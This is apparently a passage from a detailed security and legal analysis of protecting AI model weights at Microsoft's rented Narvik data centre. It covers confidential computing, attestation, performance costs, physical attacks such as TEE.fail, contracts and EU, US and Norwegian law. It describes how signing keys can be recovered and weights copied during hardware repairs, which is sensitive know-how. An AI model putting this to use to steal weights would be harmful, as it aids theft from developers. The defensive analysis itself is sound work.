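4. The processor and the GPUs each produce a signed report of their identity and condition. Nvidia builds a private signing key into every GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
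5. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the reports with a list of known good versions. Nvidia runs one such service.
6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the weights in a form that only the protected area can read.
7. Software inside the protected area decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so eight GPUs loading in parallel would need about 13 seconds for a one-terabyte model.

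Steps 3 to 5 are the attestation. Nvidia says it normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay users' requests. Attestation shows that the machine started with approved software, but that software could still have a flaw that leaks the weights. Attestation also relies on digital signatures. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms, so it is not known whether the weaknesses affect attestation.

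### Who should run the key service?

If Microsoft does not want to trust Nscale, Microsoft or the model's developer should run the key service on machines that Nscale does not administer. NVIDIA recommends a similar division in its design for protected virtual machines, in which the model provider controls the encrypted model and the keys, and releases the keys only after a successful attestation.

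The list of approved software needs as much protection as the key. If Nscale could edit the list, one of its administrators could approve a program altered to copy the weights. The key service would then release the key to that program, and the administrator could copy the weights without breaking any encryption.

Microsoft could use Nvidia's verification service without giving Nvidia the key. It would rely on Nvidia to judge whether the hardware is genuine, but it already relies on Nvidia for the hardware and firmware. If the key service were outside Narvik, a machine that restarted while the connection was down could not load its model, so Microsoft would want more than one copy of the service.

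Who is kept out also depends on which product Microsoft uses, and NVIDIA describes three. The virtual machine and container versions separate the protected area from the host's own software, so they could protect the weights even if Nscale ran that software. In the third, Confidential Bare Metal, the tenant runs everything on a dedicated machine. The infrastructure owner is outside the protected boundary, but the tenant's own administrators are inside it and could still read the weights.

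Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal is the closest match to what Microsoft probably has at Narvik. Nvidia launched it on 21 October 2026 for developers of the most capable AI models who use dedicated servers in other companies' clouds, including neoclouds, according to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). That was 13 months after Microsoft signed for Narvik, so the original contract probably did not depend on it.

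### Which racks support it?

The Rubin racks have the clearest support. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that a Vera Rubin NVL72 protects its 72 GPUs, its 36 CPUs and the links between them as a single area.

Checking so many parts together is harder than checking one server. An Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June listed new challenges, including attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system. Microsoft would need this attestation to work reliably across hundreds of racks.

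It is less certain what the GB300 racks can do. Their Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing, and Nvidia says that its HGX B200 and B300 servers can protect up to eight GPUs together, with encrypted traffic between them. Those servers use Intel or AMD processors, while a GB300 NVL72 uses Nvidia's Grace. Grace does not support Arm's confidential computing feature, because Nvidia settled the chip's design before Arm had finished the specification, according to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum to the question *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*

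NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list for the container version includes the B200 with Intel and AMD processors but omits the GB300 NVL72. Supermicro's *Secure AI*, however, advertises confidential computing on GB300 racks. In another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether the lack of support on the GB10, a small desktop chip, applied to all Grace-Blackwell chips, and was told that it applied only to the GB10.

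Nvidia's description of Rubin is probably the best guide to what the GB300 can protect. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports a briefing in which Nvidia said its new Vera processor made possible the first protected area to cover a whole rack. If Rubin is the first, the GB300 cannot offer this. It may protect the GPUs but leave the weights exposed in the Grace processors' memory on their way to the GPUs. It is also unclear whether Confidential Bare Metal works on GB300 racks.

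| Machine | GPUs in one protected area | Is traffic between GPUs encrypted? | Announced for Microsoft at Narvik? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | One, or several in a more limited mode | No | No |
| HGX B200 or B300 server | Up to 8 | Yes | No |
| GB300 NVL72 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, about 52,000 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Yes | More than 30,000 Rubin GPUs, probably in these racks |

The H100 entry comes from another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, which says Blackwell added dedicated hardware to encrypt this traffic at close to full speed.

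Narvik could therefore have two levels of protection. If Microsoft served the same private model from both kinds of rack, a thief would target the GB300s. Microsoft could avoid this by keeping its most valuable models only on the Rubin racks.

Weights that travel between racks need separate protection because Nscale may run the switches. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this traffic, but they expect it to be harder to handle in confidential mode. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that Nvidia's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. Each GPU in Azure's GB300 cluster has an outside connection of the same speed.

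### How much speed does it cost?

Published tests found that serving a model in confidential mode reduces performance by a few per cent when the software suits it. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Nvidia ran a similar comparison on B300s.

| Test | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving a model with 229 billion weights on four B200s | About 1.5% |
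| Serving the same model on eight B200s | About 3% |
| Serving a model with 397 billion weights on B300s | 1% to 7.5% |
| Training on eight B200s | 10% to 13% |
| Serving on one B200 with unsuitable software settings | 35% to 39% |

Nvidia advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, which is near the top of the range in its own results. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that the performance loss is small.

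Almost all of the delay comes from communication. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of B300s, found that the GPU's calculations ran at nearly normal speed. But Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the processor to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. The protection made a simulated step of text generation with 181 instructions take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions together, the step took only 4 per cent longer.

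Software designed for ordinary GPUs can add to the slowdown in confidential mode. *The Serialized Bridge* gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. vLLM normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step by preparing the next step while it copies out the last result. In confidential mode the copies have to wait for one another, so the same technique adds about 4 milliseconds instead. Microsoft would need to adapt its serving software, and its engineers would lose some of their usual tools for finding slow code, because Nvidia disables detailed timing and profiling in this mode to prevent leaks.

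Even a slowdown of a few per cent would be expensive at Narvik's size. If the original 52,000 GPUs supported the feature and ran 3 per cent slower, the lost capacity would equal about 1,560 GPUs, or $37 million a year at the estimated contract price. A 7.5 per cent slowdown would bring the loss to about $93 million a year. That expense may be acceptable for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but harder to justify for one whose weights are already public.

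No one appears to have independently measured how encryption affects the performance of a full Rubin rack. Nvidia promises performance close to that of an unencrypted rack, but a model spread over 72 GPUs may exchange more data than one on eight, and in Asad and Grunseid's tests the performance loss grew with that traffic.

### What Azure offers, and who uses it

Azure was the first cloud to offer confidential computing with Nvidia's H100, according to Su's *Now in General Availability*. Microsoft's announcement of the same product, *General Availability*, recommended it for small and medium-sized models. It is a poor fit for a frontier model, which needs many GPUs. The product was available in two regions, one in the United States and the other West Europe, which does not include Norway.

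Azure's newer confidential machines do not seem to fill this gap. *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026), published in February, describes general-purpose and memory-optimised versions meant for ordinary processors. Microsoft has put tens of thousands of GB300 GPUs into service as Azure virtual machines, but does not appear to sell a confidential version.

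On 19 November, Salvator (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* that the two companies were "collaborating to extend" confidential computing to bare-metal and rack-scale machines. Vera Rubin racks were already running in Azure by then, so Azure probably had the racks before confidential computing could fully protect them. Microsoft could be using an unannounced version of this protection for its own models, but nothing public suggests that it is.

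Tech Edition's report names Azure and Nscale among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. This is mildly encouraging for Narvik, since the landlord would at least know the technology. But Azure may be listed because of its H100 machines, and the report does not connect either company's use of the technology with Narvik.

Other developers of leading models have gone further in public. IT-Online reported that Google uses the technology on Blackwell GPUs to protect Gemini when it runs on customers' premises, and Nvidia described a Gemini service of this kind as a preview in April 2026. According to Nvidia, SpaceXAI and Dell protect model weights on customers' sites in the same way. In both cases, a developer puts private weights in a building someone else controls, which is also Microsoft's position at Narvik. It is unclear how large these deployments are, or whether the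 developers allow their newest models to run in them.

### Attacks by someone at the machine

In October 2025 *TEE.fail*, a study by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that physical access can defeat much of this protection. It covered the latest server protections from Intel and AMD and had consequences for Nvidia's. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from the data it recorded. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, called the method cheap and simple, although the attacker also needs control of the core of the operating system.

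The most serious result for a tenant is that the researchers recovered the keys a processor uses to sign its attestation reports. With them, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, even to the checks for Nvidia's GPUs. A key service that accepted such a report would send the attacker the key to the weights.

The chip makers do not regard this as a failure of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that SEV-SNP was not designed to stop physical attacks and that AMD plans no fix. Intel (2025) takes the same view, as it did with Wiretap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on machines with an older kind of memory.

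A software update would probably not be enough anyway. The attack works because the processor's encryption gives the same result when the same data goes to the same memory location, so an observer can gradually match encrypted values to real ones. Changing that is likely to require new hardware. Intel's list of affected processors includes the Xeon 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used in their speed tests.

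Nobody appears to have published the same attack on a GB300 or Rubin rack. The researchers tested Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory, while Rubin's Vera processors use LPDDR5X, so the attack equipment would at least need changes. The lack of a published attack is weak reassurance, because outsiders have had little chance to examine Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component of the GPU system was open source. Its researchers had to infer how some of the others worked, and they reported the weaknesses they found to Nvidia.

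### Why the landlord's building matters

In its own data centres, Microsoft uses guards and vetted technicians to prevent the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from confidential computing's protections. At Narvik, Nscale's technicians repair the machines and its joint venture runs the building. Nscale would therefore be responsible for preventing attacks that can defeat the encryption, even though the encryption is meant to keep Nscale out.

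Confidential computing would still make theft much harder. Without it, an administrator with enough rights could copy the weights remotely with a few commands. Confidential computing would probably force a thief to tamper with hardware inside a guarded hall or find a flaw in the protected software. Far fewer people could do that, and they would run more risk of being caught.

Microsoft could reduce the remaining risk by registering every machine at Narvik and releasing keys only to machines on the register. Signing keys stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless. The register would not help if a thief had taken the signing keys from one of Narvik's own machines. The best opportunity to do that is during repairs, when a technician has a good reason to take a tray out of the rack.

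A sensible rule would be to remove a tray from the register before anyone touches it. Microsoft should be wary of putting the same tray back, since a stolen signing key could still match it after the repair and a new attestation would not reveal the theft. It could accept only trays that its own staff watched throughout the repair, or that came straight from the manufacturer in sealed packaging.

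## Whose model weights could be served there, and who must protect them?

Microsoft could load several companies' models at Narvik, and OpenAI's are probably the most valuable private weights that Azure's current terms allow there. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale appears to have named a model that will run at the site. The duty to protect private weights falls first on the developer and Microsoft. Nscale's duty comes mainly from its contract, because the laws that bind a data centre operator require it to keep its service secure and running, but do not mention the models inside.

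### What does Microsoft say Narvik is for?

Microsoft has described Narvik as capacity for its cloud customers. Jon Tinter, its president of business development and ventures, promised the company's "latest and most advanced AI services" to customers in Norway and across Europe in *The port town in Norway emerging as an AI hub*, an article for Microsoft's news site (Welsch, 2025). He mentioned European customers again when Nscale announced the Rubin order in April 2026. According to The American Bazaar, Scott Guthrie said that Microsoft was using its British and Norwegian deals to help deliver AI in those regions, while it used other neocloud servers to train models.

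These statements suggest that Microsoft will serve models from Narvik, which would put working copies of the models' weights there. Microsoft could also train models at the site, since the same racks can be used for both.

There may be no model weights at Narvik yet. In July, *Nscale kjøper amerikansk KI-selskap* (Mehammer, 2026) reported that the site would start operating in 2027. In September, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reported that the builder Hent had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW and planned to finish the work in 2027. Microsoft and Aker had promised the first deliveries for 2026. One hall could still open before the others, but these reports make it less likely that Narvik was among the sites Nscale switched on in the autumn.

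Fenstad also calls OpenAI a customer at Narvik, but Bloomberg reported that OpenAI never finalised an agreement with Nscale. Fenstad was probably repeating the original Stargate plan.

### Which models do Azure's terms allow there?

The table shows what Azure's published terms would allow at Narvik. It does not show what Microsoft plans to run there.

| Weights | Who runs the model? | Could it run at Narvik? |
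|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own models | Microsoft | Yes |
| OpenAI models that Microsoft sells | Microsoft | Yes, but not for customers who choose the EU data zone |
| OpenAI models in OpenAI's own services | Probably OpenAI, as an Azure customer | Yes, and OpenAI plans to use Norwegian capacity |
| Some Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Anthropic, on Azure machines | Possibly, for customers who choose global processing |
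| Claude Fable and Mythos | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | Not as part of Azure's current offer |
| Models with public weights | Microsoft or the customer | Yes |
| Models that customers have adapted | Microsoft or the customer | Yes |

Microsoft's own models are the simplest case, because Microsoft would be both the developer and the tenant. It trains a family of models called MAI and could put them on any machine it considers secure enough.

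### OpenAI's models

Microsoft needs its own copy of OpenAI's weights to sell OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft says it hosts these models itself and that they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Under OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one. The licence covers the five years of the first Narvik order if deliveries finish by the end of 2027. It is unclear what conditions the licence sets for rented sites.

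Azure customers choose where Microsoft may process their requests, and their choices affect which models Microsoft needs at Narvik. With a "Global" deployment, Azure may send a request to any geography where the model is available. With an EU data zone deployment, Azure processes requests only in EU member states, and Norway is not one. Requests from a German bank that chose the EU data zone should therefore never go to Narvik, but with Global they might, without the bank knowing. Norwegian customers could also use the site through a regional deployment if Microsoft made it part of one of its Norwegian regions.

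In about March 2025, Microsoft said that its Azure AI services were "100% hosted by Microsoft on its own servers". That would not be literally true if the services ran on servers that Nscale owned. Microsoft later said that it hosts the models in its "Azure environment", which could include a rented machine running Azure's software. Microsoft may have changed its practice, may count rented servers as its own, or may keep these services off rented machines.

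OpenAI's weights could reach Narvik by a second route. OpenAI told CNBC that it would get computing capacity in Norway through Microsoft because this made better use of money it had already committed to Azure, Quartz reports. That commitment is worth $250 billion. OpenAI would not say how much capacity it had in mind, according to w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal*.

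Microsoft and OpenAI could each be responsible for protecting OpenAI model weights in the same data hall, depending on how the models are served. If Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model, Microsoft's engineers run it. If OpenAI rents Azure machines for a service such as ChatGPT, OpenAI's engineers probably install the model and manage the accounts that can reach it.

### Anthropic's models

Anthropic's models are less likely to be at Narvik, and the current terms do not provide for its most capable ones to run there. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, customers of Foundry, Azure's catalogue of models, can use Claude on either Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's. Anthropic operates the model in both cases, whereas Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure.

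The Azure-hosted version of Claude covers only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. It includes Opus 5.5 but not Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic aims to offer the same models on both over time, so the Azure selection could change while Microsoft is still renting at Narvik.

Customers who use Claude on Azure can choose global processing or a US data zone. There was no European data zone when InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) examined the launch in July, and Anthropic's documentation still listed none in late November. A request could therefore reach Norway only if the customer chose global processing. InfoQ quoted a Reddit comment saying that Azure-hosted Claude was deployed in Sweden but that processing could happen anywhere.

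The Narvik hardware would be suitable for running Claude. An Nvidia customer quotation in Anthropic's launch announcement describes Claude as running on GB300 GPUs in Foundry, and Microsoft ordered the same type for Narvik. This is weak evidence that Claude runs at Narvik, because Microsoft has many GB300s in its own data centres.

Anthropic also rents from Nscale directly, but in West Virginia. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that the contract covers about 460 MW and that Anthropic will use the capacity partly to run Claude. Anthropic would be the tenant there and could set its own security conditions without going through Microsoft.

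### Public and adapted models

A thief gains nothing by stealing weights that are already public. For many models in its catalogue, Microsoft provides and manages the machines and processes customers' requests. If Microsoft ran only models with public weights at Narvik, its main concerns would be customers' data, altered software and interruptions to the service.

A customer can make a private version of a public model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the customer's own data. The resulting weights may contain valuable commercial knowledge. Microsoft says that only that customer can use the fine-tuned versions of models Microsoft sells directly, and that it stores them encrypted when they are not in use. Once Azure loads a fine-tuned model to answer requests, the model has the same weakness as any other in ordinary GPU memory.

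### Who owes what to whom?

The protection of a developer's private weights at Narvik would depend on a chain of contracts. If Microsoft were serving an OpenAI model, OpenAI could set security conditions in its licence to Microsoft. Microsoft would have to meet those conditions at a site that Nscale runs, so it would need matching promises from Nscale. Nscale would need the same from Nordscale, the guards, and the companies that repair the machines.

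A company can normally enforce only the contracts it is a party to. OpenAI has no known agreement with Nscale, and Microsoft may have none with Nordscale. If OpenAI required Microsoft to report a theft within 24 hours but Nscale had a week to tell Microsoft, OpenAI's deadline would be of little use.

In a stock exchange announcement, Aker described the first Narvik agreement as containing "standard commercial terms and safeguards". Aker did not explain the safeguards, which in that context are at least as likely to concern payment as the protection of weights.

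### Azure's shared responsibility

Microsoft's general shared responsibility model, which it publishes, divides security work between Microsoft and its customers. Microsoft is always responsible for the data centre, the physical network and the physical machines. The customer is always responsible for its own data, devices and user accounts. Responsibility for the rest depends on the service.

| Arrangement | Responsible for the building and machines | Responsible for the operating system | Responsible for the weights |
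|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI runs its own model on Azure virtual machines | Microsoft | OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI |
| Anthropic runs Claude on Azure | Microsoft | Unclear | Mostly Anthropic |

The first two rows apply Microsoft's general division of responsibility to models. The third is less certain because Anthropic's documentation shows who operates Claude but not who is responsible for each layer underneath.

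This division gives Nscale no separate responsibilities. Microsoft is responsible to Azure customers for the building and the machines, even if it rents them. It can delegate the work to Nscale, but it can't refer a customer to Nscale over a broken door or a stolen drive.

OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have good reason to ask Microsoft where it places their weights. A developer can choose strong keys and limit its own staff's access, but it has no direct control over the technicians who open the racks.

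### Microsoft's rules for suppliers

Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme covers suppliers that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential information. Suppliers confirm each year that they meet Microsoft's data protection requirements. Those doing riskier work may also need an independent assessment or a recognised security certificate. The requirements also apply to subcontractors.

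Private weights would easily count as confidential information, but whether Nscale would be handling them is less clear. If Nscale only owned and repaired the machines while Microsoft held every encryption key, Nscale could argue that it never processed Microsoft's information. Microsoft could reply that a technician who removes a drive is handling its contents, encrypted or not.

Microsoft would be unwise to rely on that argument. It probably negotiated a separate security schedule, which could cover the physical risks that a general supplier programme handles poorly, such as escorts, spare parts, camera footage and control of the management controllers.

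### What have the developers promised?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a safety framework that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the security around it. All three cover the theft of weights but contain little about a landlord's staff.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet the policy's standards even in another company's environment. That month, Anthropic applied its third security standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but it did not cover the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. It defined these insiders as people who had lasting access to the systems that process weights, or could request it. A technician at a rented site might fall into that group. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2025 wording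 is a guide to its approach but may not describe its current obligations.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. The suggested controls include narrow access rights, encryption, monitoring and supply-chain checks. These would all be useful at Narvik, but the framework has no separate test for a site that a cloud partner rents. OpenAI would have to write the controls into its contracts with Microsoft.

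Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, has two main levels of protection. High-risk models should be protected against most criminal groups and insiders, and critical-risk models against the most capable attackers. The first level, roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, already covers the kind of person who might steal weights at Narvik. Microsoft wrote the framework mainly for its own models, so it is less clear how it would apply to OpenAI's weights on Azure.

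Companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them. An outsider cannot use any of the three to check security at Narvik. The frameworks would affect Nscale mainly through whatever terms Microsoft put into the lease or service contract.

### The European Union and California

The most direct legal duty to protect weights is in the EU's AI Act, which requires the provider of a very capable general-purpose model, usually its developer, to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The duty comes with selling the model in the EU, so moving a copy to Norway should not remove it.

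The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. For private weights, the code's measures include:

- a register of every device and location where the company stores weights;
- encryption during storage and transport, with decryption only into temporary memory;
- confidential computing, where appropriate;
- entry to data centres only for people who need it, with inspections for unauthorised people and devices.

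A signatory may use different measures if they achieve the same aims. The words "where appropriate" matter at Narvik because the GB300 racks probably don't fully support confidential computing. OpenAI could argue that other protections were enough, but it would still need to account for every copy of the weights stored there and control who could access them.

The code does not bind Nscale just because a signatory's model runs in its building. Microsoft is directly responsible for its own models that are capable enough to fall under these rules, while OpenAI is responsible for the models that Microsoft only resells. If Microsoft substantially changed one of those resold models, it could become the provider of the new version. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine companies for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

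California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The most natural reading of "unreleased" includes weights that stay private while customers use the model online.

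SB 53 lets developers choose how to protect their model weights, but a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the law makes some of the frameworks' promises enforceable.

### Britain and Norway

Microsoft has pulled out of Loughton, where it was to have been the anchor tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. British law therefore matters less now, though it would still apply to Nscale and any replacement tenant. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives operators closer government support in an emergency but does not itself impose security duties.

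The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add such duties for most commercial data centres of at least 1 MW, a threshold far below the 50 MW planned at Loughton. Operators would have to manage security risks, report serious incidents to their regulator within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and, in some cases, warn affected customers. Ministers would need to make further regulations before all the duties applied.

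Norway regulates data centres under its Electronic Communications Act. Since 2025 operators have had to register with the communications authority, Nkom, and maintain adequate security and emergency plans. At Narvik the operator could be Nscale or Nordscale, depending on how they divide control of the site. These rules protect the weights indirectly, because locked halls and reliable staff protect the servers that hold them.

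The Digital Security Act, in force since October 2025, requires providers of essential services and some digital services, including cloud computing, to manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents. The act could apply to Nscale as a cloud provider. Microsoft's European cloud may answer mainly to a regulator in another country, because the European rules behind the act generally assign a cross-border provider to the country of its main establishment.

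Norway's Security Act is stricter but covers fewer companies. It applies to public bodies and to companies that the government selects because they are important to national security. A selected company may have to protect certain buildings and systems and obtain clearances for staff. It is unclear whether the government has selected Nscale, Nordscale or the Narvik site. Holding a private company's expensive weights would not by itself bring a data centre under the act.

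| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Does it protect weights? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable models; the code binds its signatories | Security for the model and its physical infrastructure; incident reports | Yes, directly | Duties since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published framework, including security for private weights | Yes, through the developer's own promises | Took effect in January 2026 |
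| British critical-infrastructure status | Nobody directly | Government support for data centres | No; it concerns continuity | In place since September 2024 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centre operators and other service providers | Risk management and incident reports | Indirectly | Introduced in November 2025; status in December 2026 unconfirmed |
| Norwegian data centre rules | Data centre operators | Registration, adequate security and emergency planning | Indirectly | In force since January 2025 |
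| Norwegian Digital Security Act | Essential services and some cloud providers | Risk management and incident reports | Indirectly | In force since October 2025 |
| Norwegian Security Act | Public bodies and selected companies | Protection of nationally important systems and sites | Only if the systems holding them are covered | In force since January 2019 |

The CLOUD Act lets American authorities order American companies to hand over customers' data they control abroad, which could include weights that a developer stores on Azure. In May 2025 the United States abandoned a plan to require licences for exporting the most advanced private weights, but it still restricts exports of advanced chips.

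### If a technician copied the weights

Suppose Microsoft is serving a private OpenAI model at Narvik. A tray fails, and an Nscale technician replaces it. By mistake, a storage drive in the failed tray contains an unencrypted copy of the weights. The technician copies the drive and then sends it for destruction with the other failed parts, without disrupting the service.

#### Who must detect it?

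Microsoft should have the main responsibility, because it is responsible for the physical site under Azure's terms and knows which machines held the model. But its software might record only that a tray went offline for an approved repair. Nscale would have the other evidence in its repair tickets, door records and camera footage. If the tray came out at 10:00 and the drive reached the disposal room at 14:00, somebody would need to compare the two companies' records and ask where the drive was during those four hours.

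OpenAI would probably see neither set of records. Its duty under the EU code to account for stored copies gives it a reason to demand both sets from Microsoft, especially since no drive should ever have held an unencrypted copy. Otherwise, OpenAI might learn of the theft only when somebody offered the model for sale or its answers appeared in another service.

The public documents do not show whether Microsoft can inspect Nscale's footage whenever it wants, how long Nscale keeps it, or whether anyone routinely compares repair times with drive records.

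#### Who must be told?

The first report would depend on contracts. Nscale would have to tell Microsoft, and Microsoft would have to tell OpenAI. Neither deadline is public.

Under the EU code, OpenAI would then have five days to send an initial report to the EU's AI Office, counted from when it learned of a serious theft of weights rather than from when the technician copied the drive. If Nscale reported the theft slowly, European regulators could remain uninformed for weeks without OpenAI missing its deadline.

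SB 53 would probably not require OpenAI to report a theft of weights with no known victim, because the law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If OpenAI discovered such an incident, it would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there were an immediate danger to life.

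The duties under Norwegian law are less certain. Nscale or Nordscale might have to notify Nkom or the authority responsible for digital security, but incident rules often depend on how badly a service is disrupted, and here every customer's service kept working. Reporting the technician to the police would be sensible either way.

Customers would not automatically have a right to be told of the theft, because the weights belong to OpenAI. That would change if the drive also held their prompts, because a breach of personal data can require a report to a data protection authority within 72 hours, and sometimes a warning to the people affected. It would also change if a customer had adapted the stolen model, since that customer would lose a private model.

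Microsoft might also have to tell its shareholders. An American listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Given Microsoft's size, the loss of one supplier's model might not be material.

#### Who bears the loss?

OpenAI would suffer the first loss, because a competitor or criminal could run a model that OpenAI had paid to develop. OpenAI could seek compensation from Microsoft under their agreement. Microsoft could then claim against Nscale, and Nscale could claim against the technician or its own insurer.

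The damages passed down this chain would depend on liability limits that are not public. Cloud and data centre contracts often cap damages and exclude lost profits, although companies sometimes set a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality. The loss would also be hard to value. Training cost is one measure, but a model near retirement might be worth less than that and a new one much more.

Nscale might be unable to pay a very large claim. Rijo reports that the company had revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026. A claim for $500 million would be more than three and a half times that revenue. Microsoft might recover some of it from insurance or by withholding payments, but a promise of unlimited compensation would still be worth less than its terms suggest.

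OpenAI could also sue to stop someone from using the model. Norwegian law protects trade secrets if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. If an unencrypted copy was left on a discarded drive, the other side could argue that the owner had not taken those steps. A court order could be effective against a company with offices and customers in Europe, but it would probably be of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

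#### What if the technician worked for Nordscale?

The technician's employer would then be a separate company that Nscale only partly owns, with its own staff records and perhaps its own insurance. Microsoft would probably still claim against Nscale, its direct supplier. But it might need help from the technician's employer, with which it had no contract, to question the technician or collect evidence. A clause in the Nscale agreement could require that help.

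## Does renting from Nscale make theft of the weights more likely?

Renting from Nscale probably makes theft somewhat more likely than running the same models in a Microsoft-owned data centre of the same size. Renting makes little difference to the risk from hackers who attack over the internet, but it brings in people and suppliers whom Microsoft did not choose. The extra risk could be small if Microsoft keeps the encryption keys, controls the management controllers while the machines are in use, and makes sure Nscale vets its technicians as carefully as Microsoft vets its own. It would be large if Nscale's administrators could sign in to machines running a private model.

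### The case that renting adds risk

Every company at a site employs people whom a thief could bribe, threaten or trick. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that short-term local contractors often do routine maintenance in shared data centres. They argue that someone with regular access could get past door cards and cameras to hide a device or fit an altered part. The equipment can be cheap; RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

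Nscale is also young and growing quickly. Rijo reports that the business has used its present name only since May 2024, and Lockwood traces it to a company that provided infrastructure for cryptocurrency mining. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reports that Nscale is aiming for 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity, twelve times what it had in August 2026.

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers. One provider had not set a key that stops unauthorised changes to the network, and blamed the rush to hand over the machines. On the same cluster, a single key held by the provider gave full administrator rights on every machine. Only a handful of the providers had an automatic system for tracking security warnings, and most of the others installed updates once a month or less often. The article does not name the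 provider with the missing key, and it is unclear whether Nscale was among the 25.

Dividing the work also leaves no single company with a full view. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, describes a "trust dilemma" among a model's users, its owner and the data centre's operator. Narvik could have a fourth party, because Microsoft would stand between OpenAI and Nscale. If the weights were stolen, each company might hold only part of the evidence.

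### The case that it need not

A Microsoft-owned site with 52,000 GPUs would need about as many technicians as Narvik, since machines break at the same rate whoever owns the building. This inference weakens the argument that renting adds people, because Nscale's technicians would mostly replace Microsoft's. Renting still adds some managers, remote administrators and inspectors, and it changes who hires and vets everyone else.

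Dedicated machines remove another large group of risks. Most of the failures Nanos and colleagues found arose where several customers shared machines, networks or monitoring systems. They write that leading AI labs rent bare-metal machines for this reason, and generally let the operator view their systems but not change them. Microsoft may be the only tenant at Narvik for now, but Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* reports plans for a further 290 MW there, which could bring in others.

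A landlord can also run a data centre without access to the tenant's data, as in NVIDIA's design for protected machines. That design relies on confidential computing, which is much weaker against someone who can tamper with the hardware.

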